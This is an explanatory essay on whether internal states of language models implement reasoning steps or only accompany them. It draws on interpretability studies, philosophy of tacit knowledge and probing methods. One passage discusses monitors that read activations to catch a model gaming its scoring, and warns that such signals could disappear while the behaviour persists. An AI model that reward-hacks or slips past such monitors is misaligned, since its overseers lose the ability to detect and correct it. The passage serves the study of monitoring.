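# When an internal representation does a model's reasoning and when it only accompanies it

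## What it means to say that a model reasons internally

A large language model, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, is a computer program that continues text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model between input and output, often report that a model reasons internally. They mean that it works something out on the way to its answer without writing down the steps.

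Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) make one such claim in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". They found activity inside the model, as it processed these words, that corresponds to Texas, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. Texas is an intermediate result, something a reasoner would work out on the way to the answer.

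The model may have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, with the Texas activity as a step towards the answer. Or it may have gone straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" because its training data included a similar sentence, while the Texas activity contributed nothing.

An internal state *implements* a reasoning step when the system uses that state to produce the answer in the way the step describes. It only *accompanies* the step when it occurs with the answer but the system does not use it to produce the answer.

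Two simple machines could each have an internal switch for Texas. In machine A, the word "Dallas" closes the switch, and the closed switch together with the word "capital" triggers "Austin". In machine B, "Dallas" also closes the switch, but "Dallas" and "capital" trigger "Austin" through a separate wire. An observer who watches only the switches and the answers will see no difference between the machines. Holding the switch open stops A from answering but doesn't affect B's answer, because the switch implements a step in A's reasoning and only accompanies B's.

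The phrase "in the way the step describes" is also necessary. Suppose machine C prints nothing until its Texas switch closes, but a wire from "Dallas" selects the city. Holding the switch open stops C from printing, just as it does with A. But the switch plays no part in making the answer Austin rather than Sacramento, so it does not implement the step from a state to its capital.

A single system can also contain both routes. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku does, with two-step reasoning running alongside a shortcut.

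In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) similarly say that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses that information in what it does next. If the system never uses the information, the state may be "epiphenomenal", a by-product with no influence on the output.

### States in the activations, rules in the weights

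A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which updates them. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one token.

Attention and multi-layer perceptrons do the updating. Attention moves information between positions in the text. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, it can bring information about "class" to the position of "it". Multi-layer perceptrons process the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the Dallas example, information from "Dallas" and "capital" has to reach the final word, "is", because the model predicts the answer at that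 position.

The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer turns one list into the next. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model answers questions, whereas the activations change with every text.

"Activity for Texas" is therefore a pattern in the activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to distinguish a representation's vehicle, here the numerical pattern, from its content, here the state of Texas. Researchers use the word "feature" for both, so they can easily go from "we found a pattern" to "the model is thinking about Texas" without noticing the difference.

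The model gets from Texas to Austin by a rule, which is a different sort of thing from the Texas pattern. A rule is a general procedure for turning inputs into outputs, such as going from a state to its capital. It can be built into the processing without being written out anywhere in the system. When a pocket calculator adds 7 and 5, for example, the carried 1 exists only during that sum, but the rule for carrying is in the wiring and isn't spelled out on the chip. A language model's rules are in its weights, so failing to find a sentence about capitals in its activations is no evidence either way about whether it has the rule.

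Having a rule built in also differs from behaving as the rule requires, a point *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) takes from the philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. A system can act in line with a rule for some other reason, as machine B does, or have the rule built in but break it most of the time because other parts of its processing interfere. The rule can also be a bad one. The same paper counts affirming the consequent as a rule, such as concluding that it rained from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet." Saying that a model implements a reasoning step therefore describes how it reaches its answer, not whether the answer is good.

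### The same answers from different processes

The best-known reason not to judge a model's reasoning just by asking it many questions and checking its answers comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he attacked the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. That view grows out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which.

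Block's counterexample is a machine that has this capacity but does very little processing. The number of sequences of sentences that a person could type in an hour is very large but finite. Programmers pick out every sequence that reads as a conversation in which one party replies sensibly, and record these on tape. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue like this for the full hour.

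Block's machine is an enormous lookup table that stores each input-output pair separately and works nothing out. If the programmers have done their job, every reply is sensible, but Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". When it prints a clever pun, some programmer thought of that pun beforehand.

Block accepts that there is more than one way to be intelligent. Martians might match us in conversation with a quite different psychology, and it would be chauvinism to call them stupid for it. But he claims that at least one kind of process, looking up stored replies, is not intelligent however good the replies are. The same tolerance should extend to language models, since a model can implement a step from Texas to Austin by means that have no counterpart in a human brain.

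Nobody could build Block's machine. He calculates that with 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences to choose from, and 100 sentences in an hour's conversation, there are (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible, since he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair reply to a definition, but it doesn't help someone who suspects that an actual language model is a lookup table, because actual models have to fit on hardware. Millière and Buckner point out that language models have a limited capacity to memorise and that they produce text which appears nowhere in their training data. The models do memorise some passages word for word, but they are not literally machines of Block's kind.

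A model that is far too small to store every conversation can easily store the pair "Dallas, Austin", so its limited size doesn't rule out that it memorized this answer.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes his conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Whichever view is right, the Dallas example requires only the much weaker claim that two different processes can give the same answers. Suppose one system stores 200 American cities, each with the capital of its state, while another stores the same cities, each with its state, and a separate list of the 50 states and their capitals. Both systems give the same capital for all 200 cities, but only the second looks up the state first.

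Behaviour can still be useful evidence, as Williams and colleagues argue. They recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown, which can reveal the algorithm a system uses. Suppose each of the two systems has one faulty entry. If the second lists Dallas under Oklahoma, it will answer "Oklahoma City", an error with a recognisable source. A faulty entry in the first could give any wrong answer. Still, we cannot distinguish the two systems from correct answers alone.

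### What training on the next word leaves open

Some people think the way a language model is trained is enough to show that it doesn't reason. Developers train the model to predict the next token by repeatedly showing it text, comparing its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. These people conclude that the model only predicts the next token from word statistics, so it cannot be reasoning about Texas.

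In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reject the view that a language model is a scaled-up version of older programs that counted how often one string of words follows another, such as how often "dog" rather than "cat" comes after "The best pet is a". If that view were right, a language model would be something like Block's machine.

Millière and Buckner call the mistake the "redescription fallacy". Prediction is only the first stage of training. Developers then adjust the model with example conversations and human rankings of its replies. More importantly, the argument confuses what training rewarded with what the trained system does. If a school marks only final answers, some pupils will learn to calculate and others will memorize the answers.

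One example is grokking, in which a neural network apparently just memorises its examples for a long stretch of training, then rather suddenly starts to succeed on examples it has never seen. Beckmann and Queloz note that measures of the network's internal complexity usually fall at this point, as if it had replaced many stored cases with something more compact. The training objective is the same before and after the change, so we cannot tell from the objective which of the two kinds of process a network has ended up with.

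A model trained to predict one token at a time can still prepare further ahead. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the second line, they found activity for "rabbit" and "habit". When they altered the activity there, the probabilities for the second line's last word changed. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they investigated.

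None of this shows that the model takes two steps from Dallas to Austin, and neither does the training objective. If anything, the objective gives a reason to expect Texas activity whether or not the model takes those steps. Text that mentions Dallas often goes on to mention Texas, so representing Texas helps a model predict text whether or not this particular question calls for it. Beckmann and Queloz make the general point that any good predictor of text will have internal variables that correlate with the things the text describes. Such a correlation is therefore weak evidence about how the model reached a given answer.

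*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) makes a more recent sceptical argument, based on the architecture. It holds that the standard definitions of reasoning do not fit what language models compute, and describes a language model as an implicit Markov kernel, roughly a function from the current text to probabilities for what comes next. This description is accurate, but it applies whether or not the model's computation includes a step through Texas. It is easier to decide whether such a step would count as reasoning once we know whether it occurs.

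### What depends on the answer

The difference matters first for predicting what a model will do in new cases. If Texas moved its capital to Houston, a system that first identifies a city's state would need one corrected entry to be right about every Texan city, whereas a lookup table would need a correction for each city. The difference also matters for how far we can trust monitors, the tools that watch a model for signs of misbehaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes monitors that read activations directly more urgent. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents such monitors, which use an internal signal that occurs when a model games its scoring instead of doing its task. A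 monitor can work even if its signal only accompanies the behaviour, but further training or an unfamiliar task could then remove the signal and leave the behaviour. Tools that translate activations into readable text raise a similar worry. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found their tool's explanations informative, but acknowledge that its training does not explicitly reward faithfulness.

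Someone who wants to know whether a model implements a reasoning step can put the claim through eight tests, in this order:

1. State the rule, the rival procedures that would give the same answers, and the internal difference between them, which is a way of meeting the philosopher W. V. Quine's challenge to say what makes one of two behaviourally equivalent rules the one that a speaker follows.
2. Find out whether the intermediate result is in the model at all, for instance with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations.
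3. Find out whether the answer depends on the intermediate result, by means of an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's internal state made to see what happens to its output.
4. Find out whether one internal state serves every case of the rule, so that the Texas state behind the answer for Dallas also lies behind the answer for Houston.
5. Find out whether the ability extends to new combinations of familiar parts, such as a known city and a known relation that never occurred together in training.
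6. Match the proposed algorithm to the network, with limits on the matching strict enough that an arbitrary network would fail.
7. Check that the explanation covers the whole mechanism and has not missed a shortcut that does most of the work.
8. Decide whether a step that follows a rule is thereby an inference, or whether inference takes something more.

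## Stating the rule, its rivals and the internal difference between them

Anyone who says that a model implements a particular step is claiming that it uses one rule rather than others that would have given the same answers. We learn very little from the claim until we know what those other rules are and what would differ inside the model if it used one of them. Philosophers faced this problem long before language models existed, when they asked whether people who speak grammatically have the rules of grammar inside them or only speak as the rules require.

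### Rules that fit behaviour and rules that guide it

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes a 1972 passage in which Quine illustrates the problem with imaginary Danish schoolboys. The boys in one school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar that draws on Latin, and those in another learn it from a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they allow exactly the same sentences, and all the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* every boy's behaviour, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it.

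A rule can easily fit behavior without being used to produce it. The equations of physics fit a cyclist rounding a corner, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but nobody concludes that the cyclist is using them. More than one grammar also always fits a given language. *Knowledge and Semantic Competence* (Johnson and Lepore 2004) gives Quine's reason, which is that if one finite set of axioms (basic principles from which the rest follows) can generate a language, infinitely many other finite sets can too.

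Our only evidence for which grammar guides each Danish boy is the book he learned from, and that evidence is not conclusive. The rules may have been like training wheels, so a boy who began with the Latin-style grammar might speak by some other means at forty. Most people, like language models, learn their first language without a grammar book, so we usually lack even this evidence. Quine therefore demanded that talk of guidance "link up somehow" with what speakers are disposed to do in observable circumstances.

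Johnson and Lepore find two demands in Quine's wording. He may be asking how there could be evidence for one grammar over an equivalent one, or whether any exists. They imagine a world in which people under hypnosis write down a particular grammar. That would show that such evidence is possible, but not whether any exists for actual speakers. Someone who claims that a model reasons through Texas has to meet both demands by saying what evidence would support the claim and then looking for it.

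### Rivals that differ only on untested cases

Quine's two grammars agree about every sentence. Other rivals agree only about the cases that someone has tried. The best known is "quus", which the philosopher Saul Kripke invented in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). For any two numbers x and y,

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Every sum she has done fits both addition and quus. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about her, before she saw this sum, made it true that she meant plus.

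Kripke's puzzle is about what she meant, and therefore which answer she should give. He denies that her dispositions can settle this, because people are disposed to make mistakes and nobody has a disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime. Whatever the solution is, the question about mechanism is narrower. A machine that computes quus by adding small numbers needs some part that compares its inputs with 57 and switches the output to 5. An engineer can open the machine and look for that part. Whether the part is there doesn't depend on what the designer intended, although Kripke argues that only the designer's intentions make it a feature and not a fault.

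Rivals of this kind turn up in ordinary testing. A model might name a state's largest city whenever someone asks for its capital. If a test drew all its questions from states like Arizona and Colorado, where the capital is also the largest city, the model would get a perfect score. A question about the capital of the state containing Buffalo would expose the error, because the model would answer New York City instead of Albany. More questions can rule out such rivals one at a time, but there will always be another that differs from the rule only on questions not yet asked. No number of questions can rule out a rival that gives the same answer as the rule in every case.

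### A language with one hundred sentences

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), the philosopher Gareth Evans used a small example to show that rivals which agree in every case can still differ in ways we can detect. He was answering another philosopher, Crispin Wright, who had raised a challenge like Quine's against theories of meaning.

Evans's language has ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* stands for John and *b* for Harry, while *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy", so "Fa" means that John is bald.

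Evans deliberately kept the language finite. Anyone could memorize its hundred sentences, so the familiar argument that speakers must have rules, because a natural language has infinitely many sentences and a brain has limited room, doesn't apply to it. Nor does that argument apply to the pair "Dallas, Austin".

A theory of meaning for this language must give the truth condition of each of the hundred sentences, and three theories do this.

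The *list theory* has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. One axiom is that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald, another is that "Ga" is true if and only if John is happy, and so on.

The *21-axiom theory* has ten axioms for names, such as "*a* denotes John", and ten for predicates, such as "an object satisfies *F* if and only if it is bald". The last is the composition axiom, by which a sentence made of a predicate and a name is true if and only if whatever the name denotes satisfies the predicate. To get the truth condition of "Fa", we need the axiom for *a*, the axiom for *F* and the composition axiom.

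The *20-axiom theory* has no separate composition axiom, because each predicate axiom gives the truth conditions of sentences that combine its predicate with a name. The axiom for *F* is now that a sentence coupling a name with *F* is true if and only if the object the name denotes is bald. The truth condition of "Fa" can be derived from two axioms, the one for *a* and the one for *F*.

The three theories agree about every sentence. What could it mean, then, for a speaker to have one of them and not the others?

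Evans answers that tacit knowledge of a theory is a set of dispositions, one for each expression that the theory treats separately. For the list theory, these are a hundred simple dispositions, each to judge that one sentence has a certain truth condition. The dispositions for the structured theories are harder to state, because nobody makes a judgement with a name alone. Evans proposes that a speaker tacitly knows that *a* denotes John if and only if she has the following disposition. For any predicate, if she tacitly knows that it applies to the things with a certain property and then hears it coupled with *a*, she will judge that the utterance is true if and only if John has that property. The definition for a predicate has the same form, with the roles of names and predicates swapped.

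As it stands, this account would wrongly count a speaker with a memorised list as knowing what *a* denotes, because she too makes the right judgement whenever she hears *a* with a predicate. Evans blocks this by taking "disposition" in what he calls a full-blooded sense, in which having a disposition means having a single state that helps to cause every episode of the behaviour. So for *a* there must be a single state that helps to cause the speaker's understanding of "Fa", "Ga" and the other eight sentences about John. This is Evans's single-state requirement. Meeting it takes twenty states, each of which helps to cause the understanding of ten sentences, with two states involved in each sentence. The speaker with the list instead has ten unconnected states for the ten sentences about John.

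Evans notes that saying ten reactions have a common cause describes only the form an explanation will take, not what the cause is or how it operates. Likewise, a researcher who shows that one state causes the answers for both Dallas and Houston has not yet shown how the model gets from that state to "Austin".

### What learning and loss can reveal

Because the theories differ about shared causes, they also differ about what happens when a speaker learns or forgets something.

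Each sentence contains only one name, so a learner needs at least ten sentences to meet all ten names. Ten are enough if the teacher chooses them well. "Fa", "Gb", "Hc" and so on down to "Oj" contain every name and every predicate once. A learner who can work out from these what each word contributes can understand the other ninety sentences without having heard them, while a learner who stores sentences whole has only the original ten. The ten sentences about John ("Fa", "Ga", "Ha" and so on) would not be enough, because they contain only one name and nobody could work out from them what a sentence about Harry means.

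In Evans's more delicate version, a speaker already understands the 25 sentences that combine the names *a* to *e* with the predicates *F* to *J*. She then hears "Ff" and "Gf" in circumstances that make their meaning clear. If she can now also understand "Hf", "If" and "Jf", and no other new sentences, she has gained exactly the three that the structured theories predict. Evans accepts that this result does not strictly refute the list, whose defender could add assumptions to accommodate it. But it would still be a mystery why she gained these three and not, say, "Lj".

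Forgetting gives similar evidence. If a speaker with a structured theory forgets what *a* stands for, she loses ten sentences at once. If she forgets *F* as well, she loses 19, since "Fa" belongs to both groups. A speaker with a list can lose any number of sentences, but there is no reason for her to lose them in groups. There are about 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> ways to choose ten sentences out of a hundred, and only 20 of these consist of all the sentences with one particular word. If she loses ten at random, the chance of losing such a group is about one in 870 billion.

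Evans also mentions evidence from perception, such as experiments in which people hear a click during a sentence and say where in the sentence it came. But he thinks the decisive evidence would be a causal explanation of understanding, presumably in terms of the brain, which would let us "simply see" whether there was a common state.

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, thinks Evans has this backwards. Evans doesn't say when two neural states count as the same state, and Wright expects that patterns of learning and loss would decide which account of the brain we accept. Researchers who study language models have a similar problem, even though they can read every activation exactly. The activations for "Dallas" and "Houston" differ, so researchers have to decide what makes both count as the same internal state representing Texas. If they can group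 activations however they like, they can find a common state almost anywhere, which is why the sixth test limits the matching.

### A stored list that fails like a structured system

The one-in-870-billion figure depends on the assumption that a list loses its entries independently. Martin Davies, a philosopher who developed Evans's account in the 1980s, described a case in which this assumption is false. Thornton (2020) retells the case in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*

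Davies imagines a speaker whose mind contains the list theory. She keeps the hundred results in a memory with one cell for each sentence, arranged in ten rows for the names and ten columns for the predicates. Each cell needs two nutrients to survive, which we can picture arriving through one pipe along its row and another down its column. If the pipe for row *a* fails, all ten cells in that row die, and she no longer understands any sentence about John. She loses sentences in the pattern that the structured theories predict, even though she has stored a list.

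On a generous reading, she even meets the single-state requirement, since one of her states, the flow in pipe *a*, helps to cause her understanding of all ten sentences about John. In Davies's view, the problem is that the causal structure is not sensitive to the information in the cells. If someone wrote recipes in row *a*, the same pipe would sustain them. Machine C had a similar defect, since its Texas switch controlled whether it printed anything but not which city it printed.

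Davies's general demand, which he calls the "mirror constraint", is that the causal structure inside the speaker should mirror the structure of the derivations in the theory. Wherever the derivations of several results share an axiom, the speaker's corresponding judgements should have a causal common factor, meaning one internal state or process that helps to produce all of them. The nutrient case shows that this factor must also do what its axiom does, which for *a* is to contribute John. Philosophers dispute whether a neural network could satisfy such a condition, and the fourth test depends on the answer.

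Davies distinguishes this kind of contribution from mere nourishment by looking at how a speaker revises her beliefs. Suppose she learns that "Fa" is about Peter, not John. If a single state supplies the bearer of *a* for every sentence, changing that state also changes what she takes "Ga", "Ha" and the other seven sentences to mean. If she has the list with the pipes, she corrects only the cell for "Fa". The other nine cells stay the same because the pipes contain no information about John to update.

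Davies also uses revision to separate the 20-axiom theory from the 21-axiom theory. Suppose everyone begins to use these bare sentences about the past, so that "Fa" now means that John was bald. A speaker with one state for composition can make one change and be right about all hundred sentences, but a speaker whose ten predicate states each include their own instructions for composition has to make ten.

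| | List theory (100 axioms) | 20-axiom theory | 21-axiom theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms needed to derive "Fa" | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sentences understood unseen after ten well-chosen examples | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Sentences lost with the state for one name | no such state | 10 | 10 |
| Changes needed if *a* comes to name Peter | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes needed if all sentences come to describe the past | 100 | 10 | 1 |

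Thornton doubts that revision closes the gap. Loss also looked like a way to connect the right theory with the right causal structure until Davies came up with the nutrient counterexample, and there may be an equivalent counterexample for revision.

We can construct one by giving the list an editor. Whenever a cell in row *a* changes from "John" to "Peter", the editor makes the same change in the other nine cells of that row. The speaker now revises her beliefs exactly as a structured speaker would, but when she hears "Ga" she still reads off just one cell. In fairness to Davies, this speaker does have some structure, since the editor has to treat the ten cells as being about one person. But she uses it to maintain the list, not to understand a sentence. Similarly, training might adjust many of a language model's related answers together even though the model later produces each of them separately.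 To find out what produces an answer, we have to change something while the model is answering.

### Wright's objections

Wright raises three objections to Evans's account. He first asks why we need the structured theories, since the list theory already describes every judgement that speakers make. If we also want to record that their judgements about John have a common cause, we can keep the list and add a note that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence with *a*. An axiom about what *a* denotes seems an odd way to describe a cause.

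The nutrient case suggests a reply. Wright's note is just as true of the speaker with the pipes. To exclude her, we would have to add that the common state makes each of the ten judgements a judgement about John, and the note would then have roughly the same content as the axiom.

Thornton reports Wright's further complaint that the common state may respond to the word *a* merely as a shape, in which case the structure we have found is syntactic and has nothing to do with meaning. Alexander Miller replies that if we accept a theory only when it delivers the right meanings for whole sentences, then it is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms mention. Suppose a model sorts American cities into fifty groups and connects "group 43" with Austin. On Miller's view, the numerical label is no objection to saying that the model represents Texas, because group 43 contains the Texan cities and leads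 to the Texan capital. This seems right, though the case for calling the group Texas would be stronger if it also led to the right governor.

Wright next objects that Evans ascribes only twenty states to a speaker whose theory has 21 axioms. These states are dispositions, and someone who has all twenty already knows what to do when a name is combined with a predicate, so a separate state for composition would add nothing. But without its composition axiom, the theory implies nothing about any sentence. Wright concludes that Evans has not interpreted the theory satisfactorily.

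This objection to Evans's wording succeeds, but the mirror constraint allows a better answer than he gave, which is that his twenty states belong with the 20-axiom theory. A speaker with the 21-axiom theory needs one more state, which is used in all hundred sentences. If she lost only that state, she would lose the whole language, whereas no single loss could do this to a speaker with the 20-axiom theory. Attributing the extra axiom to a speaker is therefore a claim that could turn out to be false. Descriptions of what a model does are seldom this detailed. For example, "It combines the city with the relation" could mean that one process does all the combining, or that each relation has its own process.

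The third objection is that Evans's definitions are circular. He explains knowledge of names in terms of knowledge of predicates, and vice versa. Wright admits that this reflects how we ordinarily think about understanding a word, but he complains that a proper account of a disposition should tell us what it is a disposition to do, and in what circumstances, without assuming that we already understand the other kind of knowledge. The mirror constraint avoids the circle because it is stated only in terms of judgements about whole sentences and the causes those judgements share. We can observe that ten judgements are kept or lost together before deciding what the state that causes them denotes.

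Wright offers a comparison with homing pigeons in place of Evans's dispositions. To understand how a pigeon gets home, we might first write a program that would turn what the bird can sense into directions for flight, and then find out how the bird's brain embodies that program. The pigeon need not know the program, and its brain need not have exactly one state for each of the program's axioms. But Wright concedes that we urgently need an explanation of what it is for a system to "embody" information.

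Miller (1997) argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that this alternative presupposes the account of Evans and Davies and does not undercut it. That seems correct, because many programs would bring the pigeon home, including one that is just a huge list of places and directions. Until we can say what distinguishes a bird that embodies the list from one that embodies something more compact, we have the same problem as with Quine's schoolboys. Wright's point about numbers is still useful, since a causal common factor could be a pattern spread across thousands of units, and a researcher who expects one unit per axiom may miss it.

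### How detailed the claim should be

We can state a rule so loosely that a lookup table satisfies it, or so precisely that it excludes systems that reason in the way we meant. The psychologist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. Level 1 covers what the system computes and why, level 2 its algorithm, and level 3 its hardware. In 1986 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed a "level 1.5" between the first two, which covers the information the algorithm draws on.

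Three programs can give the state capital for each of the 200 American cities. One stores a list of each city with its capital. The other two look up the city's state and then the state's capital, but one searches its tables from top to bottom, while the other calculates where in the table to look. The three programs are the same at level 1 and all different at level 2. At level 1.5, the two that use states are the same, and the list is different. The claim that a model goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin is best understood at this level. It requires the model to use the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, but the model can retrieve those facts in any way.

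Counted in entries at this level, the two-step rule saves space only if enough different questions use the intermediate result, so we can't assume that a network would learn it because it is more economical. For capitals alone, the list needs 200 entries, while the two-step programs need 250, with 200 for the cities and 50 for the states. If the system also has to name the governor of each city's state, the list grows to 400 entries and the two-step version only to 300.

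### Whether tacit knowledge is knowledge

Evans does not think that tacit knowledge is ordinary knowledge or belief. He compares it with the state of a rat that has been sick after eating some food and now avoids it. We might say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but this "belief" shows only in its avoiding the food. A man who believes that a food is poisonous can avoid it, keep it from his family, serve it to an enemy, or take a little every day in the hope of becoming immune. For Evans, a belief can serve many projects and combines with other beliefs, whereas tacit knowledge of what *a* denotes is used only to understand and produce sentences containing *a*.

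The philosopher Stephen Stich makes the same point in an argument that Johnson and Lepore describe. Suppose you tacitly "believe" that noun phrases obey some rule R, and a wealthy theorist tells you that you will get a million dollars if they do. You have both premises but do not conclude that you are about to be rich, because the state that carries rule R does not combine with your other beliefs. Thornton goes further and denies that this state is any form of knowledge, since it has no connection with the speaker's reasons or concepts.

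Whether we credit a model with knowledge matters little when we ask what it implements. A pocket calculator implements carrying, for example, and we can say so without crediting it with knowledge of arithmetic. Evans's contrast is more useful when we apply it separately to the model's representation of Texas and to the rule that leads from states to their capitals. The rule could be as isolated as the rat's aversion and be used only for questions about capitals, while the representation of Texas also helps the model name the governor or the neighbouring states.

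## Testing whether the intermediate result is in the model

If a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas by first working out that the state is Texas, its activations must carry the information that the state is Texas. Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, but probes can give both false positives and false negatives about whether the model worked out the intermediate result.

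### How to train and score a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model represents which state a city is in while it answers a question about the city. We run the model on questions about 200 cities, save the activation at one layer and one token of each question, and label it with the correct state. We train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the activations for 140 of the cities, and score it on the other 60. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

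The simplest probes are linear. If *h* is an activation made up of *d* numbers, a linear probe for a quantity computes

w · h + c = w<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>d</sub>h<sub>d</sub> + c,

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *c*. To choose between fifty states, the probe computes one such score for each state, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The whole probe is then softmax(Wh + c), with one row of weights in *W* for each state.

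If the probe does much better than chance on the 60 new cities, the activations contain information about the state that a weighted sum can extract. Success with a more flexible probe tells us less. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if an activation preserves everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. In the extreme case, the probe could be a second language model that works out the state itself.

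Even linear probes often succeed. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) used them to look for arithmetic concepts in three models and could decode the concepts in 1,445 of 1,620 cases (89%). Many of these concepts overlap inside the models, partly because they are functions of the same digits, so the paper does not treat accuracy alone as evidence of structure specific to one concept.

### When the probe does the adding

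Suppose a model reads two numbers, *a* and *b*, and copies both to the position where its answer begins, without adding them. In the simplest case, the activation there is h = (a, b). A linear probe with the weights (1, 1) then gets a perfect score at predicting a + b, because the probe does the addition itself.

The copies need not sit in separate entries. Let the activation be h = a*u* + b*v*, where *u* and *v* are two lists of numbers and neither is a multiple of the other. There are always weights *w* for which w · u = 1 and w · v = 1, because these are two independent linear equations. With those weights,

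w · h = a(w · u) + b(w · v) = a + b.

For example, if u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 3), the activation is (2a + b, a + 3b), and a probe with weights (0.4, 0.2) outputs a + b. When a = 3 and b = 4, the activation is (10, 15) and the probe outputs 4 + 3 = 7. The weights (0.8, −0.6) give 8 − 9 = −1, which is a − b. Other weights give 5a + 2b, or any other weighted sum of a and b. Since probes can read infinitely many sums from this activation, a successful probe does not show that the model computed the sum it reads.

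Testing the probe on new pairs of numbers doesn't help, because the weights (0.4, 0.2) are right for every pair. New cases do expose a probe that memorises. If the activation only identified each city by an unrelated pattern, a probe could memorise the states of 140 cities but would have to guess the states of the other 60.

A linear probe cannot compute the product of *a* and *b* from a representation that stores them separately. Its output would have the form f(a) + g(b), so its outputs for the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2) would have the same sum as its outputs for (1, 2) and (2, 1). The products of these pairs have different sums, since 1 + 4 = 5 but 2 + 2 = 4. If a linear probe reads the product exactly, the model has already combined *a* and *b*.

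### Testing with minimal pairs

The example matters because language models carry copies of their inputs to the places where researchers use probes, as Shalev Merin (2026) found in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* The study used two standard models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two "looped" models, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, which run the same layers up to four times.

Shalev Merin used 77 mathematical word problems to make 137 sets of ten prompts, with the prompts in each set differing only in the last digit of one number. Prompts that differ in a single token are called minimal pairs, and any difference between their activations at a later token must come from the token that changed. Merin gave one probe the activations after subtracting the average for each set, which removes whatever the ten prompts have in common. A standard probe received the activations one prompt at a time.

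On problems not used to train it, the minimal-pair probe identified the digit at the last token of the prompt in 92–97% of cases in Ouro-1.4B, and in 79–88% on average in the other three models. Chance is 10%. The standard probe was right in only 12–27% of cases, and even with about 45,000 training questions the best single-prompt probe reached 52%. The digit was present, but its effect on the activation was small compared with the differences between questions. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks some information.

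The study also weakens the evidence from successful probes. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe could recover both a digit from an added sentence about the number of benches in a nearby park (96–100%) and a word for the benches' colour (99–100%). Every token that Shalev Merin varied left a trace at the position where the answer begins, so a probe for a "computed" value there may itself be computing that value from the inputs.

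One remedy is to measure how well a linear probe could predict the value from copies of the inputs alone. Shalev Merin calls this score the copy ceiling and counts only the part of the probe's score above it. A score above the ceiling shows that the model has combined the inputs, but not that it has added them, because an indiscriminate mixture of *a* and *b* could make their sum and their difference equally readable. The next step is to change the operation and see whether the activation changes to match.

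In one set of problems for Ouro-1.4B, a girl has some stickers, a friend either gives her more or takes some, and she then uses a few. The answer is a + b − c in one version and a − b − c in the other. Shalev Merin removed the copies of the inputs and the answer's digit from the activations just before the last digit of the answer, then measured how much of the remaining variation a + b and a − b each explained. They explained 0.6% and 0.4%, respectively, in the addition problems, and 0.1% and 0.8% in the subtraction problems.

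The activation followed the operation, though only weakly. It could also reflect the finished answer with *c* added back, because (a + b − c) + c is a + b. Shalev Merin concedes that no choice of label for the probe can distinguish this possibility from the model working out a + b first.

### Control tasks and baselines

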